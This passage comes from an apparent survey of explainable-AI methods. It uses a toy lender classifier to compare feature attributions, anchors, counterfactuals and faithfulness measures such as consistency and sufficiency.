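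DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also do not approximate the model near an input. Both pass contributions back through the network using their own rules instead of the chain rule. As a result, two networks that compute the same function can receive different attributions, which could not happen if the attributions approximated the function.

Dropping the signs of the gradients is a smaller change that also takes a method out of the framework. Many saliency maps show the absolute value of each gradient, which Smilkov and colleagues found produced clearer pictures for photographs. But a model with only positive weights cannot match a score that falls as a feature rises, so the equivalence derived above applies to SmoothGrad only when it keeps the signs.

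### Several correct answers for one applicant

The table gives attributions under several methods and settings for p, the refused applicant with a credit use of 0.5, an income of 0.4 and a score of −0.1. For SmoothGrad, we also apply the lender's formula to noisy inputs that fall outside the square.

| Method | Setting | Credit use | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | σ = 0.1 | +0.52 | +1.00 |
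| SmoothGrad | σ = 0.3 | −0.11 | +1.00 |
| Occlusion | replace with 0 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline (0, 0) | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline (1, 1) | +0.70 | −0.60 |
| SHAP | applicants spread evenly | +0.24 | −0.10 |

The slope for credit use is +1 up to 0.6 and −2 above it, so SmoothGrad's weight is 1 − 3·P, where P is the probability that noise pushes p's credit use above 0.6. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, P is 15.9% and the weight is +0.52. When it is 0.3, P is 36.9% and the weight is −0.11. The weight changes sign at a standard deviation of about 0.23. Both weights are averages of +1 and −2, so neither matches the slope for any applicant.

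For SHAP, the average score over all applicants is −0.24. If we fix credit use at 0.5 and let income vary, the average rises to 0. If we fix only income, at 0.4, the average falls to −0.34. If we fix both, we get p's own score of −0.1. Whichever feature we fix first, credit use adds 0.24 and income subtracts 0.10.

These numbers measure different things. The gradient measures how p's score would respond to a tiny increase in either feature. SmoothGrad averages this response over imaginary applicants scattered around p. SHAP compares p with the average applicant, and by that comparison p's credit use raises the score and p's income lowers it. The income figures of +1 and −0.10 are both correct despite their opposite signs, because a higher income would raise p's score and p's current income is below average.

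Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) compares p with an applicant who has no income and uses no credit. From (1, 1), it compares p with an applicant who has the highest income and uses all available credit. Income then counts against p, who earns less than that applicant, and credit use counts strongly in p's favour.

Occlusion and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) agree exactly, and LIME and KernelSHAP would agree with them if they replaced features with zero. This is because every input they use has a credit use of at most 0.5, where the score is linear. None of the four methods would test the model on applicants beyond the bend.

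The SHAP figures also help to reconcile the framework with Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's claim that Shapley values correspond to no clear region or simple classifier. Here the fitted model is g(z) = −0.24 + 0.24·z1 − 0.10·z2, where z1 and z2 indicate whether we know each of p's features. This model is simple, but its inputs are masks, so it can't predict the score of an applicant whose credit use is 0.7. Han and colleagues themselves say that fitting a model with binary inputs to one with continuous inputs, as LIME does, is not true function approximation.

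### No explanation fits everywhere

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for explanations. Define the distance between the score and the family of simple models as the worst error of the best simple model:

d(s, G) = min over g in G of the largest loss of g over all inputs.

If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood of x, then by the theorem its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of x is at least d(s, G).

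The proof constructs that neighbourhood as the straight line from x to the input where g* has its largest loss over the whole input space. The largest loss on the line is therefore the largest loss of g* over all inputs. Since d(s, G) is the smallest value that any model in G can achieve for this quantity, the largest loss of g* on the line is at least d(s, G).

For the lender, with absolute error as the loss, the best linear model gives credit use a weight of −0.2 and has a maximum error of 0.36, so d = 0.36. The gradient explanation at p extends to the linear model x1 + x2 − 1, whose error is largest for applicants with a credit use of 1. At (1, 0.4) it predicts a score of 0.4, but the actual score is −0.8, so the error is 1.2. The line from p to that applicant is a neighbourhood of the kind the theorem guarantees.

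The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The proof never uses ε, so the conclusion holds for every model in G, including ones that explain nothing. The bad input may be very far from x, so the theorem does not show that the explanation fails near x. It also does not show that a different explanation would succeed on the second neighbourhood. One does succeed for the lender, where a linear model with a weight of −1.4 for credit use is off by at most 0.12 on the line from p to (1, 0.4). But one can construct scores that no linear model fits well on the new line. The theorem does imply that calling an explanation faithful, without saying where, is an incomplete claim unless the model itself is simple.

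An experiment by Han and colleagues supports the stronger reading, in which different methods perform best in different neighbourhoods. They trained networks on two datasets: 2,938 records of life expectancy by country and year, with 20 features, and 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24. For 100 random test cases, they used each method to identify the least important features, then perturbed those features and measured how much the prediction changed. A smaller change means that the method was better at identifying unimportant features.

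LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when normally distributed noise was added instead. In each case the best methods were those whose own neighbourhood resembled the test, so a ranking of methods on such a test partly reflects the choice of disturbance.

### Recovering a model that is already simple

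If the model is linear, d(s, G) is zero, so the theorem does not imply that an explanation fails anywhere. Han and colleagues use this case to check methods. A method passes if, whenever the model belongs to the family G, some noise distribution of the type the method uses makes the fitted g equal to the model.

Suppose the lender dropped the penalty for heavy borrowing and always used s = x1 + x2 − 1. The gradient and SmoothGrad would return (1, 1) for every applicant, at any noise level, and so pass. Gradient × input, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, would multiply each weight by the applicant's own value. They would return (0.5, 0.4) for p and (0.2, 0.9) for an applicant at (0.2, 0.9). Credit use would rank first for p and income first for the other applicant, although the lender weights the two features equally. The same would happen with LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion with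 zero as the replacement value.

Han and colleagues explained a linear regression on the life-expectancy data at 100 test points. SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered the model's weights, while the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the input. Logistic regression on the credit data gave similar results. Han and colleagues also compared standard implementations of the seven methods with versions built from the framework, using 1,000 perturbations where a method needed them. Each standard implementation was closest to its own counterpart.

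These datasets may be an easy test of the framework, because the networks barely outperformed the simple models. On the credit data, logistic regression was right 74% of the time and all three networks 75%. On life expectancy, the best network's squared error was 17% lower than linear regression's. If the networks' outputs were nearly linear, with few sharp bends, methods that differ only in how large a region around the input they cover would give similar attributions.

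Multiplying by the input can be justified. Smilkov and colleagues point out that in a linear model, a feature's weight times its value is a reasonable measure of what it contributes to the total. But a feature with a value of zero can then never receive credit. If black is coded as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. The check therefore identifies methods that recover slopes, and someone who wants contributions has no reason to prefer those methods.

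Integrated Gradients passes if the multiplication is left out. Methods that use masks can miss a feature's effect entirely. For example, if the score is sin(2πx) and the input is 0.5, the score is 0 both at the input and when a mask sets the feature to zero. Any method that tests only those two values assigns the feature no effect, although the score varies between −1 and 1. Han and colleagues therefore recommend additive noise for continuous features and masks for features that are either on or off. For features with several discrete values, such as the number of previous loans, they find none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one.

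### Choosing the neighbourhood

In this framework, the best explanation depends on a neighbourhood that the user has to supply, but users rarely know which one they want. A loan applicant who asks why they were refused does not have a noise distribution in mind, and the developers of these methods have often chosen one by eye. Smilkov and colleagues settled on noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values because the resulting maps looked sharp while keeping the structure of the image, and they note that the ideal level varies between images. On the lender's scales, p's weight for credit use is positive at 20% noise and negative at 25%.

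One reply is that the purpose of an explanation should determine which inputs are relevant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the form of an explanation, such as a list of weights, does not determine which claim about the model it expresses, so its purpose and use have to. If p can change credit use by at most 0.1 before reapplying, the relevant inputs are those within 0.1, and the gradient describes the model correctly at all of them. If an auditor wants to know how p compares with other applicants, those applicants are the relevant inputs, and SHAP with them as the background is a better choice.

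Choosing the distribution of perturbations to suit the user's question works well when the features are meaningful and the user can say what might change. It helps less with photographs, because it is hard to say which distribution of pixel noise corresponds to any practical question. Even for loan decisions, the question may only narrow the distribution's width to a range within which a feature's attribution still changes sign.

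A sensible precaution is to compute the explanation at several widths and show how well each one fits. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they acknowledged that a highly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even locally, and they suggested estimating the fit on the sampled inputs and showing it to the user.

A wide neighbourhood can even make the explanation wrong at the input itself. The best linear fit around p with noise of 0.3 gives p a score of −0.33, but the true score is −0.1. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce the model's output at the input it explains. Their method forces the linear model to match the output at that input and keeps the number of features small, but the user still has to set the width of the neighbourhood.

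### Why methods disagree

Practitioners often saw these differences without knowing what caused them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. They considered methods to disagree when the top features were different, were ranked differently or had opposite signs. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in the first and against it in the second, and the data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

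Opposite signs can both be correct, as in the income figures for p. The interviewee's example may have been a real error, but we can't tell from the signs without knowing what each method compared.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.

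On news articles, most pairs of explanation methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on what the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

The pattern of agreement on COMPAS closely matches the framework. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which return slopes, agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, which return slopes multiplied by the input. Every pairing across the two groups disagreed strongly.

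Krishna and colleagues suggested that methods have more trouble finding the true explanation of a complex model, and so produce different false ones. This may account for part of the disagreement, which was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression. But slopes and contributions differ even for a linear model, where both can be exactly right.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and found that they had no agreed way to choose between them. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. For another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two proposed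 measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce disagreement between explanation methods by adding their agreement to the model's training objective. This could make a model easier to explain, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because methods can all make the same mistake. In the lender example, all four methods would miss the bend.

More recently, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between methods to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and to dependence between the features in the data. In hourly bicycle rental records, for example, the effect of the hour differs between working days and other days, and methods handle this differently. Their algorithm splits the input space into regions where interactions and dependence are small. With two regions, 21–42% of the original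 disagreement remained, depending on the model and the measures compared, and with at most eight regions, 2–16% remained. They warn that smoothly changing effects may need many regions.

The lender's classifier has neither source, because its score is the sum of a function of credit use and a function of income, and the applicants are spread evenly. All the local measures that Herbinger and colleagues compare would give p the same +0.24 and −0.10. The differences in p's table come from the choice of neighbourhood or baseline and from whether a method returns slopes or contributions. Splitting the space to reduce interactions would not address these differences.

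Two recent papers examine other causes of disagreement between explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) keeps the prediction model fixed and groups a continuous feature into bins. For up to 94% of cases, SHAP values changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. With five or more bins, binning changed LIME's explanations no more than rerunning LIME on the same case did, so some apparent disagreement with LIME may be sampling noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP explanations of different models that make the same predictions. Such models can have different scores behind the same labels, and SHAP explains the scores.

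Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, perturbations and other settings, and that otherwise it reflects those choices. This is a good rule for comparing SHAP with a gradient, but it is too strict for methods whose relation is known. If the lender's score were linear, SmoothGrad would return the same weights at every noise level. The change in p's weight for credit use from +1 to −0.11 as the noise increases must therefore come from a bend in the score, and the noise level at which the weight starts to fall roughly indicates how far away the bend is.

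## Rules and counterfactuals as statements about regions and boundaries

Anchors and counterfactuals explain the label instead of the score. Neither assigns weights to features, so there is no need to choose between slopes and contributions. The main difficulty is determining how much of the input space such an explanation describes correctly.

### Precision and coverage

Each condition in an anchor concerns a single feature, so together the conditions define a box around the explained input x. If f is the classifier's label and z is a random input, then

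coverage(R) = P(z satisfies R),

precision(R) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies R).

Günther and colleagues call an anchor perfect if its precision is 1. The table gives both measures for several rules that p satisfies.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1 | 0.73 |
| Credit use at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Income at most 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Income at most 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
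| Credit use at most 0.5 and income at most 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The condition "income at most 0.4" is right for every applicant it covers. It shows that no level of credit use leads to approval at p's income, which the gradient did not show. "Credit use at most 0.5" is right for 75% of the applicants it covers, but the lender refuses 73% of all applicants, so this condition is almost no help in explaining why p was refused.

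Rules with a precision just below 1 need more care, because precision doesn't measure how close the exceptions are to the input being explained. "Income at most 0.6" has a precision of 0.95, so it is wrong for only one in twenty of the applicants it covers, but those applicants are all in the bottom tip of the V, directly above p. If p's income rose to 0.55, the lender would approve p, but the rule would still predict a refusal.

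*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced these rules because readers cannot tell where a linear explanation applies. In LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad", the word "not" has a positive weight, and a reader might expect it to be positive in other sentences too. The corresponding anchor is that a sentence containing both "not" and "bad" gets a positive label. This rule does not apply to sentences missing either word. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95, so they would choose the income rule with exceptions over the other one.

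### Finding anchors by sampling

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each step. To estimate a candidate's precision, the algorithm generates inputs that satisfy the rule and runs the classifier on them. For tabular data, it holds the features in the rule fixed and takes the rest from a real row. For text, it replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech. The algorithm concentrates its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

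This guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that the rule's precision reaches the threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.05. But no finite sample can show that a rule has no exceptions. Suppose training had left the lender's classifier approving applicants in a stray square 0.02 wide, centred on (0.5, 0.35). The rule "Income at most 0.4" would then have a precision of 0.999, and someone who tested it on 300 random applicants would still have a 74% chance of seeing only refusals.

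In tests on three tabular datasets with three models each, the average precision of anchors on new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, falling slightly below the 95% target in two of the nine combinations. Applying LIME's explanations to every new case would give a precision between 65.7% and 81.0%. The higher precision of anchors came with lower coverage, between 1.1% and 28.6%, so an anchor often applied to very few other people.

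Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases or answer "I don't know". After one explanation of an income classifier, students shown an anchor were right in 100% of the cases they attempted, and those shown a LIME explanation in 68.3%. The anchor group attempted 43.1% of cases and the LIME group 89.2%. On a classifier that predicted rearrest, both groups were right about 98% of the time. After two explanations of the income classifier, the LIME group was right slightly more often, at 89.9% against 87.4%. Anchors more consistently helped people recognise when they did not know, and people applied them faster in every comparison.

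Anchors are least useful for borderline cases. One person in the income data was so close to the boundary that almost any change altered the prediction, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be preferable for such cases, although users may still apply it too widely.

### Rules with a logical guarantee

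Logical methods use proof instead of sampling. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) define two kinds of feature set. A set is sufficient if every input that agrees with x on those features gets the same label as x. A set is contrastive if some change to those features alone produces a different label. The authors look for sets of both kinds from which no feature can be dropped.

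For p, income alone is both sufficient, as the perfect anchor showed, and contrastive, since a higher income would get p approved. Credit use alone is neither. This kind of explanation is much less helpful for approved applicants, because the lender refuses anyone whose income or credit use is 0. Every approval therefore depends on both features, and the only sufficient set is the whole application.

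An algorithm can find an irreducible sufficient set by starting with all the features and trying to remove each one in turn. At each step, a solver searches for an input that agrees with x on the other features still in the set but gets a different label. If no such input exists, the algorithm removes the feature. This takes one query per feature, though a single query may be slow. The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the features, and a smaller sufficient set may exist.

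Ignatiev and colleagues ran this procedure on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, which averaged 27 features. The sufficient sets contained an average of 9.0 features for tree ensembles and 19.7 for ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. Even for such small networks, guaranteeing a prediction required fixing most of the input features on average.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

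Finding the smallest set is a much harder problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) study classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1. They call a set S of features δ-relevant if fixing those features at their values in x and choosing the others at random leaves the label unchanged with probability at least δ. A strictly sufficient set has δ = 1.

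For any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part of the difficulty comes from the number of possible sets, and the PP part comes from the probability that fixing a set's features preserves the prediction, which is hard to compute exactly even for a single set.

Approximating the smallest set is also hard. With d features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. Returning all d features already achieves a factor of d, so the theorem rules out any substantially better guarantee. The theorem still holds if the algorithm may ignore probabilities close to δ, a relaxation that removes the need for exact counting.

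The theorem is a worst-case result for classifiers in the form of logical circuits. ReLU networks can imitate these circuits, but some trained networks may be much easier to explain. If the distribution is uniform and each condition fixes a feature's exact value, finding the smallest set also finds the anchor with the highest coverage, and vice versa. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that their results carry over to many of the distributions used for anchors. An anchor search that finishes in seconds may therefore have missed a much shorter rule.

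They also give a reason to allow some exceptions. An attacker can often change an image classifier's label by altering one small patch. A strictly sufficient set must rule out all such patches, so it has to cover much of the image, however small the object is. The explanation would be faithful, but it would no longer show where the object is.

### Rules that follow a slanted boundary

A box fits the lender's slanted boundary badly. The largest box that contains p and has no exceptions covers 40% of the square. The rule "credit use plus income is at most 1" also has no exceptions, but it covers 50% of the square and follows the whole left arm of the V.

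In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) generate rules of this kind. A space explanation is any logical formula about the features that guarantees the stated label for every input satisfying it. The formula can combine several features in one inequality.

The method takes a proof about one input and keeps only what the proof needed. Applicant p has credit use of 0.5 and income of 0.4. The proof assumes that the lender approves p and derives a contradiction. The penalty for heavy borrowing can only lower the score, so approval requires credit use and income to add up to more than 1, but p's add up to 0.9. The proof used only the sum of the two features, so it also shows that the lender rejects every applicant whose sum is at most 1.

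Logicians call the formula in the middle of such a proof a Craig interpolant. It follows from the facts about the input, contradicts the assumption of a different label, and contains only the variables they share, which here are the input features. There is usually more than one interpolant. For p, an algorithm that stays close to the facts could return "at most 0.9", and one that goes as far as the assumption allows could return "at most 1".

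Labbaf and colleagues tested five interpolation algorithms on three networks. The table gives averages for the three of intermediate strength.

| Task | Input features | Hidden neurons | Inequalities per explanation | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 50 | 51 | 0.04 seconds |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20 and 10 | 46 | 0.3 seconds |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 200 | 209 | 10 seconds |

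The most conservative algorithm kept every feature fixed, so its explanations covered only the input itself. The least conservative produced formulas with an average of 67,331 inequalities for the digits.

Few people could use a rule with 51 inequalities, let alone 209. For the heart model, removing every redundant inequality shortened the formulas from those three algorithms to an average of between four and six inequalities, but took 8 to 17 seconds per explanation. For the other two networks, this reduction did not finish within the two-hour limit for the dataset.

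Labbaf and colleagues compared their interpolation method on the heart model with one that gives each feature its own interval. The interval method needed about 40 solver queries per explanation and loosened 79% of the features, while interpolation needed one query and loosened all of them. Neither method's region generally contained the other's. When interpolation started from an existing set of intervals, it produced strictly larger regions.

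Because the method needs only one query, its running time hardly grew with image size. It grew faster with depth, in tests on networks with one to four hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Labbaf and colleagues attribute this to their solver, which is not optimised for neural networks. The networks they tested are also much smaller than a photograph classifier.

### Strong and weak counterfactuals

A counterfactual can also describe a region, but only if every closer input is guaranteed to have the original label. Günther and colleagues call any input with a different label a weak counterfactual, and the nearest such input a strong counterfactual. Only a strong counterfactual provides this guarantee.

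The boundary point nearest to p is (0.55, 0.45), and approvals begin immediately beyond it. Knowing that no approval is closer, p can conclude that the lender refuses everyone within 0.071 of p. This circle covers 1.6% of the square, compared with 40% for the anchor "income at most 0.4". Unlike the anchor, however, the strong counterfactual shows the shortest way out of the refused region.

The applicant at (0.85, 0.95) is a weak counterfactual for p. The lender approves at that point with a score of 0.05, but if credit use rises by 0.03, the score falls to −0.01 and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual is also poor advice, because p would have to borrow more to match it, although the higher income is the only reason for the approval. With this higher income and p's original credit use, the score would be 0.45.

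According to Günther and colleagues, practical methods return weak counterfactuals, because they search for a close input without proving that none is closer. They also prove that, even for very flexible classes of model, a strong counterfactual or a perfect anchor limits what the model can do on other inputs, whereas a weak counterfactual or an imperfect anchor does not.

Finding the nearest counterfactuals exactly can be slow, and many may be equally close. Ignatiev and colleagues measured distance by the number of changed features and tried to list every nearest counterfactual for the tree ensembles. In 428 of the 3,755 cases, the search did not finish within the five-minute limit. In the rest, the median number of nearest counterfactuals was 19 and the largest was 17,697.

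One proposed kind of counterfactual covers more than one point and doesn't have to be the nearest. It specifies which features change and to what values, which must stay as they are, and which may take any value. A solver proves that every input fitting this description gets the new label. For the tree ensembles, an explanation changed 2.0 features on average and held 8.2 fixed. For the networks, it changed 2.1 and held 20.6 fixed, so it left fairly little free. For p, it would leave nothing free, because every approval depends on both features.

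Ordinary methods can produce counterfactuals that are far from minimal. The method from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* changed about 20 features on average for both the trees and the networks, and it found a valid counterfactual for the networks in only 89% of cases. Another method, DiCE, almost always succeeded and changed an average of 2.3 features for the trees and 2.1 for the networks, close to the proved explanations. The number of changed features is only one measure of distance, and a method that minimises a different one may do badly on this one without being wrong.

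### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

Even a strong counterfactual can be useless. With the stray pocket around (0.5, 0.35), the nearest approved point to p would be 0.04 away, inside the pocket. The explanation would then say that p could have got the loan by earning slightly less. That would be true of the classifier, and the change would provably be the nearest one, but there may be no applicant in the lender's data who was approved for that reason.

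Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path that crosses no decision boundary connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same label. The lender's original V is a single connected region, so one correctly approved training example would justify every approval in it. A counterfactual in the pocket is justified only if the pocket also contains such an example.

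Their test for unjustified counterfactuals works as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the explained input that just reaches the nearest correctly labelled training example of another class.
2. Sample many points in the ball and keep those to which the classifier gives that example's label.
3. Link points that are close together, so that chains of points stand in for continuous paths.
4. Check which groups of points connect to the training example.
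5. For the remaining groups, search further out, one shell at a time, for a connection to other training examples.

Groups that never connect are unjustified. The sample has to be dense, because a sparse one can miss a small pocket or link two separate regions.

The first column of results below shows how many test inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. Laugel and colleagues then selected the inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified, and ran three existing methods on them. Growing Spheres looks for the counterfactual with the shortest straight-line distance to the input. HCLS looks for the one that the model classifies most confidently within a maximum distance, and LORE looks for the one that changes the fewest features.

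| Data and classifier | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified, Growing Spheres | Justified, HCLS | Justified, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84% | 86% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 93% | 95% | 100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

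Unjustified regions were common, but the methods produced counterfactuals in them less often than one might expect from the first column. On the recidivism data, at least 94% of the counterfactuals were justified, even for the selected high-risk inputs. The rates for iris are more worrying, but that dataset is small and low-dimensional.

Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS and LORE did better because they tend to move further from the input and so pass over small pockets. If so, a user who insists on the nearest counterfactual is more likely to get an unjustified one. The risk also depends on the classifier, since logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers that copy the label of the single closest example have no unjustified counterfactuals by design.

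A counterfactual can be connected to the training data and still be far from it. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) add a measure of proximity in a companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. They divide the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly labelled example of its class by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, Growing Spheres scored 0.82 and HCLS 12.98, so the HCLS counterfactual was about 13 times as far from the nearest such example as that example was from its neighbour. With a different classifier on the same flowers, 17.8% of counterfactuals were not connected to the training data.

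### Boundary distance and nearby data

Both the distance to the boundary and the amount of data beyond it affect whether a search finds a useful counterfactual. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured the two together in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*. They used large pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a linear classifier, called the head, on top of each encoder and searched for counterfactuals among the embeddings.

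They estimate boundary distance as the gap between the scores of the top two labels, divided by the length of that gap's gradient. The same calculation gave 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.071 for p. Because the heads are linear, the estimate is essentially exact for the boundary between those two labels. They measure data support by the distance from the embedding to the 20th nearest example of the runner-up label, so a smaller distance means more support. The search then moves towards the runner-up label, within a fixed radius and a fixed number of steps.

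The search changed the label much more often for some encoders than for others with nearly the same accuracy. On MNIST, this rate differed by 65 percentage points between two encoders whose accuracy differed by one point. For film reviews, it differed by 19 points between two encoders with equal accuracy. Scale may explain some of this, because the search used the same radius for every encoder on a dataset, and the same distance can be large in one embedding space and small in another.

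Gemou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the embeddings fixed and retraining only the head from different random starting points. The table shows the largest differences between heads for some of the encoders.

| Data | Encoder | Range in accuracy (points) | Range in search success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Simple shapes | ResNet-50 | 0 | 13 |
| MNIST | ViT | 1 | 22 |
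| Film reviews | BERT | 0 | 33 |
| Film posters and plots | ViT and RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |

A small shift of the lender's boundary has a similar effect. If retraining moved the left arm of the V so that approval required credit use and income to add up to more than 1.05, the decision would change for only 2.9% of applicants. But p's distance to the boundary would grow by half, from 0.071 to 0.106, and a search with a radius of 0.1 would no longer find an approval. A retrained model that is just as accurate could reject an applicant who has spent a year following a counterfactual.

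The heads in this experiment may vary more than fully trained ones would. The training loss of a linear head has no separate minima where different runs could end up, so the differences probably arose because training stopped early. But in another experiment, Gemou and colleagues changed the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and this moved the boundary systematically. The search succeeded less often when the average distance to the boundary was larger, while accuracy hardly changed.

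Boundary distance predicted search success much better than accuracy did, and adding data support improved the prediction further. Some searches crossed the boundary but ended in areas with few examples of the new label, like the pocket in the lender example. In two MNIST examples, an ordinary search failed, while one that was also drawn towards examples of the new label succeeded. That search also adjusted its step size and radius to the data, so the pull towards those examples may not fully explain its success.

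All these counterfactuals are changed embeddings, and there may be no realistic image or text that would produce them. Gemou and colleagues retrieved the nearest training examples to show what kind of input each search was approaching, but they note that these examples are not counterfactuals. A changed embedding has to be turned back into an input before anyone can act on it, unlike a changed income, which a loan applicant can read directly.

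## Measuring agreement between an explanation and the model

An anchor's precision is a measure of faithfulness, and researchers have proposed similar measures for other explanations. Some measures compare labels and others compare scores, and they use different sets of inputs, so the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues treat an explanation as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra", and define two measures. Let f(x) be the label of x, e(x) its explanation, and x′ another input drawn from the data distribution. Then

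consistency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x)),

sufficiency at x = P(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x) applies to x′).

Consistency is measured over the inputs that received the same explanation, while sufficiency is measured over every input that has the property named in the explanation, even if that input received a different one. Suppose the explanation for labelling a photograph "savannah" is that it contains a zebra. A second photograph also contains a zebra, but the explanation for its label is that it contains a baobab tree. The second photograph is included when measuring the sufficiency of the zebra explanation, but not its consistency. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives its global version.

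Consistency and sufficiency can differ widely for the rule "income at most 0.6". Suppose an explainer gives this rule to every refused applicant with an income of at most 0.6 and to nobody else. Its consistency at p is 1, because the lender refuses everyone who receives the rule. Its sufficiency is 0.95, because the rule also applies to the approved applicants in the bottom tip of the V. Suppose a second explainer gives the rule to everyone with an income between 0.4 and 0.6 and a credit use between 0.4 and 0.7, whatever the decision. The lender approves half of these applicants, so consistency at p falls to 0.5, but sufficiency stays at 0.95.

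Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from Adult, a census dataset on incomes. For a 38-year-old farm worker with a predicted income of at most $50,000, a loose anchor search returned a rule that 2,364 people in the test data also received. All of them had the same prediction, so the estimated consistency was 1. But the rule applied to 7,438 people, and 389 of them had the other prediction, so its sufficiency was 0.95. A stricter search returned a rule with a sufficiency of 0.98, but only 53 people received it.

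### How common explanations fare

When the explanation is a decision tree, consistency and sufficiency are equal, because each path through the tree applies to exactly the inputs that follow it. Suppose the lender keeps its own classifier and uses the earlier four-box tree only to explain it. Applicant p falls in the box for incomes up to 0.5, where the lender refuses 98.5% of applicants. Over all applicants, global consistency and sufficiency are both 0.83.

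The tree's labels match the lender's decisions for 89.5% of applicants, so its accuracy is higher than its global consistency of 0.83. Accuracy compares each applicant with the majority decision in the box, while global consistency is the chance that two random applicants from the same box get the same decision. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that one minus global consistency lies between the error of the best guess from the explanation and twice that error. Here the error is 0.105, and one minus global consistency is 0.17, which lies between 0.105 and 0.21.

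For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision, but consistency has no fixed relation to precision. Attributions are harder to assess because a list of weights usually comes without a region specifying which other inputs it applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore consider only the consistency of attributions.

The gradient does badly on this measure. Every applicant with credit use below 0.6 has the gradient (1, 1), and the lender refuses 70% of them, so consistency at p is 0.70. The lender refuses 73% of all applicants, so someone who learns p's gradient should be slightly less sure that the lender refused p than someone who knows nothing about p. Global consistency is 0.609 with the gradient, compared with 0.606 if every applicant gets the same empty explanation.

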